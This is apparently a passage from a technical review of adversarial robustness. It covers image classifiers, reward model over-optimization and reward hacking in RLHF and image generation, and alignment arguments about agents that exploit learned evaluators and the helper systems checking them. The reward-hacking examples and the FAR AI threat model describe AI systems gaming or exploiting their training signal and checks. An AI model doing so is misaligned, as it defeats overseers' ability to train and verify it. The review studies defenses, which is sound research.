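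Yin and colleagues' generator also trains on altered versions of unrelated photographs, but it raises their energy instead of equalizing their class probabilities. A high energy doesn't rule out a confident prediction. If an image scores −5 for "dog" and −10 for "cat", its energy is about 5, well above the ideal value of zero for real images, but the softmax probability of "dog" is still 99.3%.

Yin and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, using confidence to detect unfamiliar images. Each cell gives detection performance without an attack, then under an attack within an L2 radius of 1.

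| Training | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 87.6% / 63.6% | 96.3% / 83.1% | 85.0% / 79.0% |
| Joint generator | 87.1% / 64.8% | 96.1% / 83.3% | 89.2% / 82.6% |
| RATIO | 91.6% / 75.2% | 98.4% / 91.3% | 100.0% / 100.0% |

On photographs, the generative loss made almost no difference, and RATIO did better in every column. Giving the joint generator RATIO's heavier image alterations didn't close the gap, so the difference probably comes from the objectives. No single score from this network was best for every kind of unfamiliar input. Energy detected noise better than confidence did, at 99.8% even under attack, but without an attack it was worse for house numbers, at 80.1% compared with 96.1% for confidence.

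Results were less favourable on datasets with more classes. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the joint generator beat RATIO on attacked photographs but did worse on unattacked ones and on noise. On ImageNet, where Yin and colleagues didn't test RATIO, joint training of a ResNet-50 reduced detection of CIFAR-10 photographs from 72.4% to 66.0% and detection of noise from 86.8% to 69.0%.

Joint training caused overconfidence on CIFAR-100 as well as on familiar ImageNet photographs. On CIFAR-100, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 4.2% to 18.4%. For the ImageNet ResNet-50, it grew from 9.2% to 15.0% with training searches of up to 15 steps, and to 24.6% with searches of up to 30. RATIO had a gap of 19.4% on CIFAR-10 in the same tests, but Yin and colleagues left out a correction that Augustin and colleagues had used. Training on so many unrelated images makes RATIO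 underconfident on real ones, and in the original experiments, dividing all the scores by a suitable constant after training reduced the gap to 2.7%. A similar correction might help the joint generator on ordinary photographs, but it wouldn't make the network better at recognizing unfamiliar ones.

RATIO is the better detector, but the joint generator produces better images, with an FID of 9.12 on CIFAR-10 compared with RATIO's 21.96. Yin and colleagues propose combining the two objectives but haven't tested this.

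### Changes that the training distance leaves out

Suppose a photograph 224 pixels high contains a sharp vertical boundary between black and white. Moving the boundary sideways by one pixel changes 672 colour values by 1 each, an L2 distance of about 26 and an L∞ distance of 1. Few people would notice the difference, but common training radii for such photographs are about 3 under L2 and 4/255 under L∞, so adversarial training at these radii never includes the shift.

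Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, measured how well robustness to one kind of change transfers to others. They used ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes, training each network against one kind of attack and testing it against five. These include spatial attacks, which bend the image slightly; recolouring attacks, which shift its colours; and JPEG attacks, which change the numbers stored in a compressed JPEG file. The researchers set the attack sizes so that people noticed each kind about equally often. The last column counts only images on which the network withstands all five attacks.

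| Trained against | No attack | L∞ | L2 | Spatial | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| Spatial | 77.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 65.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Perceptual distance | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

Training against L∞ attacks gave almost no protection against L2 or spatial attacks. Training against L2 attacks transferred better, but the network still withstood all five attacks on only about one image in eight.

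The last row shows Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy, perceptual adversarial training. It replaces the pixel distance with LPIPS, the activation-based measure that Srinivas and colleagues also used. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tests with people, LPIPS based on AlexNet correlated at 0.94 with how often viewers noticed an attack. Because LPIPS covers several kinds of change, the network became more robust to spatial and recolouring attacks without training on either.

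This remedy broadened the protection, but training used only a fast, approximate attack. When Laidlaw and colleagues ran a stronger attack limited by perceptual distance, the network in the last row kept only 2.4% accuracy. LPIPS is also a learned measure, so it may assign a small distance to two visibly different images. Training may then teach the classifier to ignore a difference that people care about.

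A larger training radius doesn't solve the problem either. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested networks against six attacks that were not used in training, including warping, artificial fog and snow, and striped noise. For each attack, a score of 100 means matching the accuracy of networks trained against that attack. Raising the L∞ training radius from 1/255 to 4/255 raised the average score from 30.7 to 42.3. Raising it further to 32/255 improved the score against L∞ attacks from 72.1 to 88.1, but lowered the average for the six other attacks to 31.8.

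Networks trained under L2 reached a higher average, 50.7, at a radius of about 9.4, and doubling the radius barely changed the result. The standard network scored 14.0, so both kinds of training gave partial protection against unfamiliar attacks.

The difference between norms persists in recent networks. After joint training under L2, Yin and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L withstood L2 attacks much better than before, but its accuracy under L∞ attacks of radius 4/255 fell from 59.4% to 51.9%. Joint training also did little to protect against some ordinary kinds of image damage, such as reduced contrast. On CIFAR-10 images with reduced contrast, the adversarially trained network had an error rate of 33.3% and the joint generator 32.9%, compared with about 8% for both on undamaged images.

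All these tests show that the protection depends on how the search changes its input, but they measure classification after limited changes, so they don't show what a long search would produce. If an engineer searches over camera angles, lighting or the inputs of an image generator instead of pixels, a small step can move the image a large pixel distance. Robustness to small pixel changes is therefore weaker evidence that the target is safe in these searches.

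### When the classifier learned the wrong concept

In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that adversarial training can make a classifier rely more on misleading features. They tested 20 adversarially trained networks on five benchmarks, including one with water birds pasted onto land backgrounds and land birds onto water. These networks relied on backgrounds more than standard networks did.

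For example, a linear rule might predict a label y, either +1 or −1, from two inputs. The first input describes the object and always equals y, while the second describes the background and equals y plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. A rule that uses only the object, with a weight of 1, has no error on ordinary inputs, so standard training cannot reduce the error by also using the background.

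An adversary with an L2 radius of 0.5 can shift the rule's output by 0.5 times the length of its weight vector. With all the weight on the object, that length is 1, and the squared error under attack is 0.25. Giving the object and the background a weight of 0.5 each reduces the length to 0.71, so the adversary can shift the output by 0.35. The average squared error under attack is then about 0.19, even including the noise in the background. Adversarial training therefore favors the rule that uses the background, because the adversary must split its limited change between two features.

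The effect depends on the norm. Under L∞, the adversary can shift the output by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 1 for both rules, so using the background does not help. But if the background input is twice as large, a weight of 0.5 on it alone gives the same average output and halves the adversary's shift. This matches the theory of Moayeri and colleagues, in which L1 and L2 training increase reliance on misleading features, while L∞ training does so only when those features have a larger scale than the real ones. Blue sky in photographs of horses may be such a feature.

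In the toy data set of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training stopped the classifier from using the extra features because the adversary could reverse each of them. Here the background is too strong to reverse, so the classifier can use it as a second, robust source of evidence. Robust training can therefore make a classifier rely less on faint static and more on a conspicuous background.

A search against the two-input rule changes the object and the background equally. With photographs, the corresponding result is a recognizable picture with something extra, either alongside the object or in place of it. When Augustin and colleagues searched for "fish" with RATIO networks trained on Restricted ImageNet, a person appeared in the picture because the training photographs often showed anglers holding their catch. Training the networks to give equal probabilities on unrelated images had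 not removed this association.

More varied training data can help, as Santurkar and colleagues found with horses and zebras. Another remedy is to label the misleading feature as well as the class. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) divided the training images into groups, such as water birds on land, and minimized the loss on whichever group did worst. A classifier that relies on the background does badly on groups where the background is misleading, so this training penalizes that reliance. But someone has to identify the misleading feature and label it before training starts.

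Searches against robust classifiers can help with that step, because a picture like the one with the angler shows the researchers what to label or which photographs to add.

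## Reward models trained on adversarial text

Developers routinely optimize language models against a reward model, which is trained on people's preferences to score responses. Where a program can check an answer, as in mathematics, developers now mostly use the program instead. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) argues that reward models remain valuable for tasks such as counselling and creative writing, where quality is hard to define or check. Adversarial training makes reward models harder to exploit, but in experiments so far it has mostly delayed exploitation rather than prevented it.

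### How over-optimization happens

A reward model assigns a score r(x, y) to a response y to a prompt x. It is trained on pairs of responses in which a person preferred one, y⁺, to the other, y⁻. Training raises the predicted probability of that preference, σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ is the logistic function. A score difference of 2 gives a probability of 88%. The language model being trained, called the policy, then generates several responses to each prompt. The reward model scores them, and each update makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The standard method also subtracts a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model.

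Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this search goes too far. A fixed "gold" reward model stood in for people. It labelled the pairs used to train other reward models, the proxies, and it also judged the responses optimized against them. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For the simplest search, which samples many responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, the gain in gold score followed

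R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and disappears at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. In reinforcement learning, adding a KL penalty gave no measurable improvement in the gold score reached at a given divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the experiments gave no explicit law for how the results depend on the amount of preference data.

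The problem persists in recent models. Baldo and colleagues trained a policy to write a counsellor's next reply, using a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. On a separate counselling benchmark, the policy's average score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by step 200, while the reward model's score kept rising. By then, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay". In a similar experiment with short stories, almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

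When a search against a standard image classifier goes wrong, it produces static that is easy to see. These replies and stories were readable because the policy was a fluent language model before the search began. As in Direct Ascent Synthesis, the readability came from the search rather than from the reward model. Readable text therefore doesn't show that the reward model is robust or that the response is good, and some failures show up only when someone compares many responses.

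The policy also learns only from the reward model's scores, not from its input gradient. Making that gradient meaningful therefore can't help directly, though it explains much of the benefit of robust image classifiers. Hardening a reward model has to work by reducing the number of high-scoring bad responses that the policy can find.

### An injury classifier used as a filter

In 2022 Redwood Research adversarially trained a safety classifier for text. A language model added one sentence to a short story, and the classifier was meant to reject the sentence if it introduced an injury. With a cautious threshold, even the version without adversarial training let an injury through only about 0.003% of the time. But contractors using software that helped them reword sentences fooled this version every 13 minutes.

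After the classifier had trained on several thousand such examples, the contractors needed 26 minutes to fool it. Its failure rate on ordinary stories was about 0.002%, but the margin of error was too large to distinguish this from the earlier rate. Redwood later said its first account of these results was too positive.

The classifier was used as a filter, and the language model's sentences weren't optimized to raise its score. The 0.003% failure rate is the relevant measure for that use. The time an attacker needs to find a failure is more informative for an optimization target, since a policy in training makes far more attempts than a contractor can. Baldo and colleagues' policy produced about 100,000 scored responses in 200 training steps.

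### A policy trained to find bad responses

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a second policy in place of human attackers. The difficulty is to know that a response is bad without asking a person, so they relied on a second reward model. Let R₁ be the model under attack and R₂ the other one, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The method works as follows:

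1. The adversarial policy writes a response. If R₁ scores it above the average ordinary response to the same prompt, the policy receives the reward R₁ − λR₂, with λ between 8 and 12. Otherwise it receives a much lower reward.
2. Keep the responses that pass this threshold and whose value of R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses.
3. Pair each one with an ordinary response that R₁ scores above average, and label the ordinary response as the preferred one.
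4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack that one.

The large λ makes the search favour responses that R₂ scores very low. Suppose one response scores 2 on R₁ and 1 on R₂, while another scores 0.5 and −2. With λ = 1, the adversarial policy would receive a reward of 1 for the first and 2.5 for the second. With λ = 10, it would receive −8 and 20.5.

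In a test with a gold reward model, Bukharin and colleagues counted an attack as successful if R₁ scored the response above average and the gold model scored it almost two standard deviations below average. The full method succeeded on 92.9% of training prompts. Using equal weights reduced the success rate to 16.4%, and removing the threshold on R₁ reduced it to zero.

The attack also worked on three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. According to human raters, it succeeded on 100%, 83% and 79% of the prompts, compared with 13% to 20% for an older attack that replaces words with synonyms. Some of the high-scoring responses only repeated the prompt, and others contained nonsense.

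In adversarial training on images, an altered image keeps the label of the original. The adversarial responses here have no original, so their label depends on R₂. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses a bad response if both reward models score it highly. Disagreement between the models is also informative only in extreme cases. Its correlation with the gold score was −0.70 among responses from the adversarial policy but −0.05 among ordinary ones.

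After two rounds of training, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the hardened reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on ordinary ones, but their peak quality in the test with a gold model was only slightly higher. The hardened model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs, was 84.0%, compared with 83.3% for the ordinary one. The main benefit was a longer period of safe optimization, which matters because developers often can't tell when quality has peaked. Adversarial training took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar to one another.

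### Altering text without a small distance

Adversarial training on images assumes that the right label doesn't change within a small radius. There is no agreed radius for text, since adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewording can preserve it. Text also consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words), so a small step along a gradient doesn't usually lead from one token to another.

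Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, replaced the radius with a rule about scores, namely that an altered text should not outscore the original. If the original scores s and the altered version s′, their training loss includes the penalty

w · max(0, s′ − s)²

where w sets its strength. An alteration that lowers the score costs nothing, one that raises it by 0.5 costs 0.25w, and one that raises it by 2 costs 4w.

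They used this penalty with three kinds of alteration: small random edits to characters and words, token swaps chosen using the model's gradient, and unrelated sentences added to the text. They also tried PGD on the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. This is the closest equivalent of the image method, but the altered embeddings may not correspond to any real text. A fifth method trained the model to give paraphrases similar scores.

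The tests on reward models used pairs of a better and a worse response. In the editing tests, an attacker changed the worse response until it outscored the better one, trying 256 variants at each step for up to 512 steps. The insertion test measured how often inserting an unrelated sentence raised the score of the better response. The table gives the attack success rates for medium-strength training, with the average number of editing steps in brackets, counting failed attacks as 512 steps. Accuracy is the average on two sets of ordinary preference pairs.

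| Training | Small edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps proposed by a language model | Inserted sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% | 63.3% |
| Small edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% | 63.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% | 63.2% |
| PGD on embeddings | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% | 63.3% |
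| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% | 63.4% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% | 62.7% |
| Combined, without paraphrases | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% | 62.9% |

Training on inserted sentences almost eliminated that weakness but left the model open to most token swaps, and training on swaps hardly helped against insertion. Image classifiers were also vulnerable to kinds of change left out of their training. Combining the training methods gave the lowest or equal-lowest attack success rate for every attack except swaps proposed by a language model. Those swaps succeeded at least 96% of the time against every model, and none of the training methods included them.

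Training a model to resist one kind of alteration can even make it more vulnerable to another. Tamber and colleagues also tested rerankers, which score passages for a search engine. Training a reranker on small edits raised the success rate of sentence insertion from 21.1% to 23.0%, and training on sentence insertion raised the success rate of gradient-guided swaps from 97.9% to 100%.

The success rates are high partly because the attacker had a large budget, so the number of steps is more informative. Combined training nearly tripled the number of steps for small edits and gradient-guided swaps, and raised it by about 70% for swaps proposed by a language model. These improvements are about as large as the doubling in Redwood's attack time.

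Both the penalty and the test assume that an alteration doesn't make a response better. This is reasonable for an unrelated sentence, but hundreds of plausible word swaps could correct a mistake. If the reward model then gave the response a higher score, that score would be correct, but the test would count it as a failure. Some attacked CIFAR-10 images caused the same problem because they came to look like another class.

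### Policies trained on hardened reward models

To test whether this robustness helps in practice, Tamber and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model with each of three reward models, one ordinary and two hardened with the combined method at medium and high strength. The policies trained with the hardened reward models drifted less from the starting model, and the high-strength policy drifted least. The researchers then used another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to compare the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts.

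| Hardened reward model | KL penalty | Prefers policy from hardened model | Tie | Prefers policy from ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium strength | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| Medium strength | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |
| High strength | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
| High strength | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% |

All four differences in the judge's average scores were statistically significant, but there was no significant difference between medium and high strength. The gains are modest, and the judge is a single model that may reward some of the same superficial habits as the reward models.

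The high-strength reward model predicted held-out preferences less accurately than the ordinary one, but the judge preferred the policies trained with the high-strength model. Robust image classifiers had shown a similar mismatch between accuracy and usefulness as an optimization target. A developer who chooses a reward model by its accuracy on ordinary preference pairs could therefore pick the worse target.

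Baldo and colleagues had a less encouraging result. They collected the habits their counselling policy had exploited and built about 15,000 preference pairs that ranked a good reply without these habits above one that had them. Adding these to the roughly 30,000 original pairs raised the reward model's accuracy only from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a new policy on the new reward model, its benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing. Most of the habits the new policy exploited differed from the earlier ones.

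This is consistent with the results of Bukharin and colleagues, whose hardened models also failed eventually, though later. Their attack stopped working after two rounds, but that shows only that one kind of search no longer found successful attacks. The counselling experiment used one round of retraining, and its data and reward model are private, so other researchers can't check whether further rounds would have helped.

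Baldo and colleagues instead propose looking for new exploits throughout training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses and may describe a suspicious habit that the reward model seems to score highly. A judge model then checks each new response for every habit on the current list, and each match subtracts 0.5 points from the reward. Late in training, the average benchmark score was 3.84, compared with 3.39 when training with the reward model alone. The score still fell from a peak of 3.92 to 3.80 at the last step, and the method can only penalize a habit after it has appeared.

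Other methods look for signs of exploitation inside the reward model. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train one policy to exploit a frozen reward model, and train a second model, the auditor, to recognize the exploits from the reward model's activations. The auditor lowers the reward for suspicious responses when the real policy trains. *HARVE* (2026) removes the directions associated with known exploits from the reward model's final layer, without retraining the model. Both methods depend on the activations differing between good and exploitative responses, so neither could detect an exploit that is a metamer of a good response.

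### Pessimistic reward models

A reward model can also become safer by giving lower scores to whatever the search finds, without anyone first deciding which responses are bad. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tune a reward model r to minimize

V_r(π) − V_r(π_ref) + β · L(r)

Here V_r(π) is the average score of responses found by a search against r, V_r(π_ref) is the average score of responses from a reference policy, and L(r) is the usual loss on human preferences. At each step, the search samples 64 responses per prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The first two terms lower the scores of these responses relative to those from the reference policy, while the last keeps the reward model consistent with the human preferences. Yin and colleagues' joint training of image classifiers has a similar structure.

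Xu and colleagues trained policies to summarize online posts, with and without a KL penalty. The table shows how often a judge model chose a policy's summary over one written by a person.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model was almost useless as a target, while the pessimistic one gave the best result in the table. But the ordinary model with a KL penalty did nearly as well, so on this task pessimism was mostly a substitute for the penalty. Pessimism helped more on a task of continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the true score was known. The pessimistic model reached 98.3, compared with 91.8 for the ordinary model with a KL penalty and 95.0 for the best competing method. All these models had only about 1 billion parameters.

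The best summarizing policy had a KL divergence of 114 from the reference policy, about ten times that of either policy trained with the penalty. Large drift alone therefore does not indicate exploitation, and the smaller drift that Tamber and colleagues observed is weaker evidence than their judge's preferences.

Xu and colleagues also prove that the policy found by their objective does about as well as any other policy of the same type that the preference data cover well, and that the gap shrinks as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes that the reward model can represent people's true preferences exactly, and it guarantees little about responses unlike any in the data.

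Pessimism can also mean lowering the reward wherever the reward model is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) notes that earlier methods usually did this by combining the scores of several reward models. The near-zero correlation that Bukharin and colleagues found for ordinary responses suggests that penalizing disagreement among these models would often add noise rather than useful caution.

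*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and Nishimori, 2026) adapts the idea of a certified radius by calculating the smallest change to the reward model's parameters that would flip a response from above the group's average to below it, or the reverse. Responses that a small change would flip get less weight in training. The radius measures distance between reward models, so the method doesn't require defining a small change to a text. A large radius shows that a judgment is stable but doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

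### Image generators tuned on reward models

Developers also tune image generators on reward models that predict which pictures people will prefer. Unlike text, images can be changed by small amounts, and some tuning methods pass the reward model's gradient through the image to the generator.

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tuned a generator on each of three rewards and on a combination of two. Every version produced distorted objects, such as duplicated limbs or a human body merged with a bear's head. They then collected 202 pairs of images, one distorted and one clean. Eight existing reward models scored the clean image higher only 39% to 68% of the time, counting ties as half, where guessing would give 50%.

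A detector that Hong and colleagues developed from about 200 examples scored 80%. Adding it to a reward based on human preferences raised the generator's realism score from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. The distorted pictures were often easy to recognize, so being recognizable doesn't guarantee quality in images either.

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking to adversarial attacks and cite Kawar and colleagues' robust classifier as evidence that robustness helps. They consider it impractical to train an equally robust reward model, because that would take a larger model and more labelled data. They instead flatten the reward during tuning, replacing r(x) with the lowest reward near the image:

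min over ‖δ‖ < ρ of r(x + δ) ≈ r(x − ρ∇r/‖∇r‖)

In practice, the method takes one small step that lowers the reward, then uses the gradient at the new point. If an image scores highly only because of a precise pattern of pixels, the step breaks the pattern and the reward disappears. The method also perturbs the generator's parameters in the same way.

The largest improvement came with the tuning method AlignProp. The tuning target was HPSv2.1, a reward model for image preferences, and a second reward model, PickScore, served as a check. On one set of prompts, ordinary tuning raised the HPSv2.1 score from 23.57 to 24.93 but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21. With flattening, HPSv2.1 rose to 32.02 and PickScore to 21.53. Part of the benefit may come from more effective optimization rather than less exploitation, since the target score also rose much more. The gains with other tuning methods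 were mostly smaller. Kim and Sim describe their test with 17 human raters as too small to be conclusive.

Flattening leaves the reward model unchanged, so its weaknesses return if someone tunes a generator without flattening. Adversarial training would change the model, and it may be more practical for images than Kim and Sim suggest. *CLIPAG* (2023) adversarially fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder and obtained perceptually aligned gradients, which were good enough to make pictures from text without a separate generator. PickScore and the HPS models are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, so a developer could start from a robust CLIP instead. It is uncertain whether the robustness would survive training on preferences.

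Other methods restrict the search. *GARDO* (2025) attributes the problem to generators moving outside the region where the reward model is reliable, and *MIRA* (2025) keeps the generated images close to what the original generator would produce.

In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) update the reward model while the generator trains. When generated images start to score higher on average than a set of high-quality reference images, they take this as a sign of reward hacking and train the reward model to tell the two sets apart. In 70% of comparisons, people preferred the resulting images to those from Flow-GRPO, which keeps the reward model fixed, though the paper is inconsistent about whether this figure refers to image quality or aesthetics. The reference images came from another generator, Qwen-Image, so the updated reward model can also learn to favour that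 generator's mistakes.

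## Whether an agent should search against a learned evaluator

Developers who tune a policy on a reward model can stop the run if they notice quality falling. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, worry about a harder case, in which a very capable agent chooses among plans scored by a learned evaluator. They have drawn conflicting lessons from adversarial examples. Some want to make the evaluator more robust. Others want to build agents that don't aim for a high score, and still others think an imperfect evaluator is good enough as long as people keep correcting it.

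### Whether more training removes the squiggles

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Zack M. Davis, 2024) starts from the worry that a network trained to recognize birds may have learned a "squiggly" boundary that includes many obvious non-birds and excludes many birds. Ordinary test photographs rarely fall in the misclassified regions, so high accuracy doesn't rule them out. Davis thinks this matters even without an attacker, because it means the designers don't know what their system has learned.

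Part of the cause may be the useful but invisible features that Ilyas and colleagues found. Davis takes another possible cause from *Adversarial Spheres*. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million new ones. But its decision boundary was an ellipsoid with most of its axes too long or too short, so it misclassified some points that lay exactly on the spheres.

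A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose the space has 500 dimensions, and the network assigns a point to the inner sphere if Σ aᵢxᵢ² is less than 1. It classifies every point correctly only if every aᵢ is between 0.59 and 1. Now suppose half of them are 0.3 and half are 1.3. For random points on the inner sphere, the sum averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.03. On the outer sphere, it averages 1.35 with a standard deviation of about 0.05. Both averages are more than six standard deviations from 1, so random testing would practically never find a mistake, and the network is a nearly perfect filter for random points. But it misclassifies a point on every one of the 500 axes, which makes it a bad optimization target.

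Davis then discusses adversarial training. On handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues' robust network withstood L2 attacks until the search radius reached about 4. At that radius, many of the changes were meaningful to people, such as removing part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4 or a 7. Gaziv and colleagues used robust networks to alter photographs, and these changes also affected people's answers.

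These results bear on a 2018 disagreement between two alignment researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected networks trained by gradient descent to mislabel some inputs that look ordinary, and doubted that any realistic amount of computing power would prevent this. Christiano guessed that classifying every small perturbation correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly, but that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both. Davis tentatively sides with Christiano.

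Davis also grants that learned models rarely leave out a whole part of a concept, as a human programmer might. Image generators, for example, don't leave nostrils off faces. But a function that judges actions correctly almost all the time can still be unsafe for guiding an enormous search over highly unusual actions.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how robustness changes as networks and training data grow, and Bartoldson and colleagues have since measured this for small images. Robust accuracy rose with scale, as Christiano expected, but they estimate that matching human performance would take an impractical amount of computation. Their result covers only one small L∞ radius. It would be stronger evidence if robustness to kinds of image changes left out of training also rose steadily with scale.

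### What adversarial training would have to know

A commenter on Davis's essay objected that adversarial training needs a model of the permitted attacks, such as all changes within an L2 radius of 3, and that the designers of a powerful agent don't have one. An agent that can choose any plan it is able to carry out has no reason to stay within a small distance of plans that people have already rated.

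It also needs correct labels. A photograph of a dog usually keeps its label after a small change, but two plans that differ in a single step can have very different results. Designers could instead ask people to rate each new plan, but that would be slow, and experiments by Gaziv and colleagues suggest that human raters also have exploitable weaknesses.

Another commenter doubted that a robust classifier is possible for every category. A tiny change to a business plan might decide whether the business makes money, so the border between profitable and unprofitable plans could be extremely tangled. Someone replied that a border doesn't have to be smooth to exist or to be learnable. Both points can be right, but a tangled border rules out the usual training method, which gives every point within the training radius of an example the same label.

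The objection about permitted attacks seems correct for training with a fixed radius. Researchers have trained reward models without a fixed radius by taking the label from a second reward model or from a rule about scores, but any errors in that model or rule carry over to the trained model. Researchers could test the objection by hardening an evaluator against one kind of search and measuring how much protection remains against a kind that nobody planned for. In the experiments on images and reward models so far, some protection usually remained, but far from all of it.

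### Helpers that a main system could exploit

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR AI, argues that this is a central safety problem. It distinguishes the main system, which acts in the world, from helper systems, which train or check the main system. The helpers' weaknesses are the greater concern, because a main system that exploits a helper during training can learn the wrong goals.

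The danger depends on the main system's ability to exploit the helper and on its incentive to do so. Ability grows with computing power and with knowledge of the helper, which may range from a rough idea of its methods to full access to its parameters. The incentive is greatest when the helper's output is the training signal. FAR AI rated five approaches, and describes the ratings as subjective:

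| Approach | Ability to exploit | Incentive to exploit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Helpers that assist people in judging difficult work, for example through debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitating a model that consults copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools that only test or inspect the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

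Imitation is safer because the main system only has to match the demonstrations, but this also limits it to roughly human performance. Testing tools provide no training signal, but systems can still end up exploiting them. If a system fails a check, its developers will probably adjust the training and try again, and each new attempt is another chance to pass this way.

There is good evidence that capability alone doesn't make a helper robust. FAR AI trained an adversary against KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any person. The adversary was trained with less than 14% of the computation used for KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. A later adversary still won 76% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, although 2,048 are enough to make it strongly superhuman. KataGo had these weaknesses even though Go programs train specifically to withstand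 an opponent.

In 2023 FAR AI gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would do so afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. It counted the problem as solved if attackers couldn't in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller errors remained. The hope for a late solution comes partly from cryptography, where codebreakers defeated one standard after another for decades but have not yet broken AES, the cipher the United States adopted in 2001.

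FAR AI would welcome robust helpers but prefers alignment methods that still work when some helpers have weaknesses. Developers could stop the main system from querying the tools that inspect it, run several very different checks, or choose training objectives that put less pressure on the helper. Different checks are only partly independent, because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another.

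The essay also proposes measuring how quickly robustness improves with scale compared with ordinary performance, which would help to settle how much hardening can achieve. If robustness improves more slowly, the gap between the two will widen as systems become more capable. Bartoldson and colleagues' curves provide this measurement for image classifiers attacked within a tiny radius, but such classifiers are a poor stand-in for an evaluator of plans.

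### Vision as a smaller version of the problem

Stanislav Fort nevertheless thinks image classifiers are the right place to begin. *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* (2024) argues that vision and alignment have the same structure. People can recognize a tortoise or a good outcome but can't write down the function they use, so designers try to convey it through examples. The trained model's outputs then match human judgments on almost every fixed test, but an active search finds serious disagreements. As with the two spheres, such errors can be too rare to find by chance and still exist in vast numbers.

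Vision has clear benchmarks and cheap experiments, and Fort expects researchers will have to solve it on the way to solving alignment. He doesn't expect adversarial training to be the solution, because he thinks the method removes mistakes one at a time and there are far too many of them. He hopes for methods inspired by biology instead.

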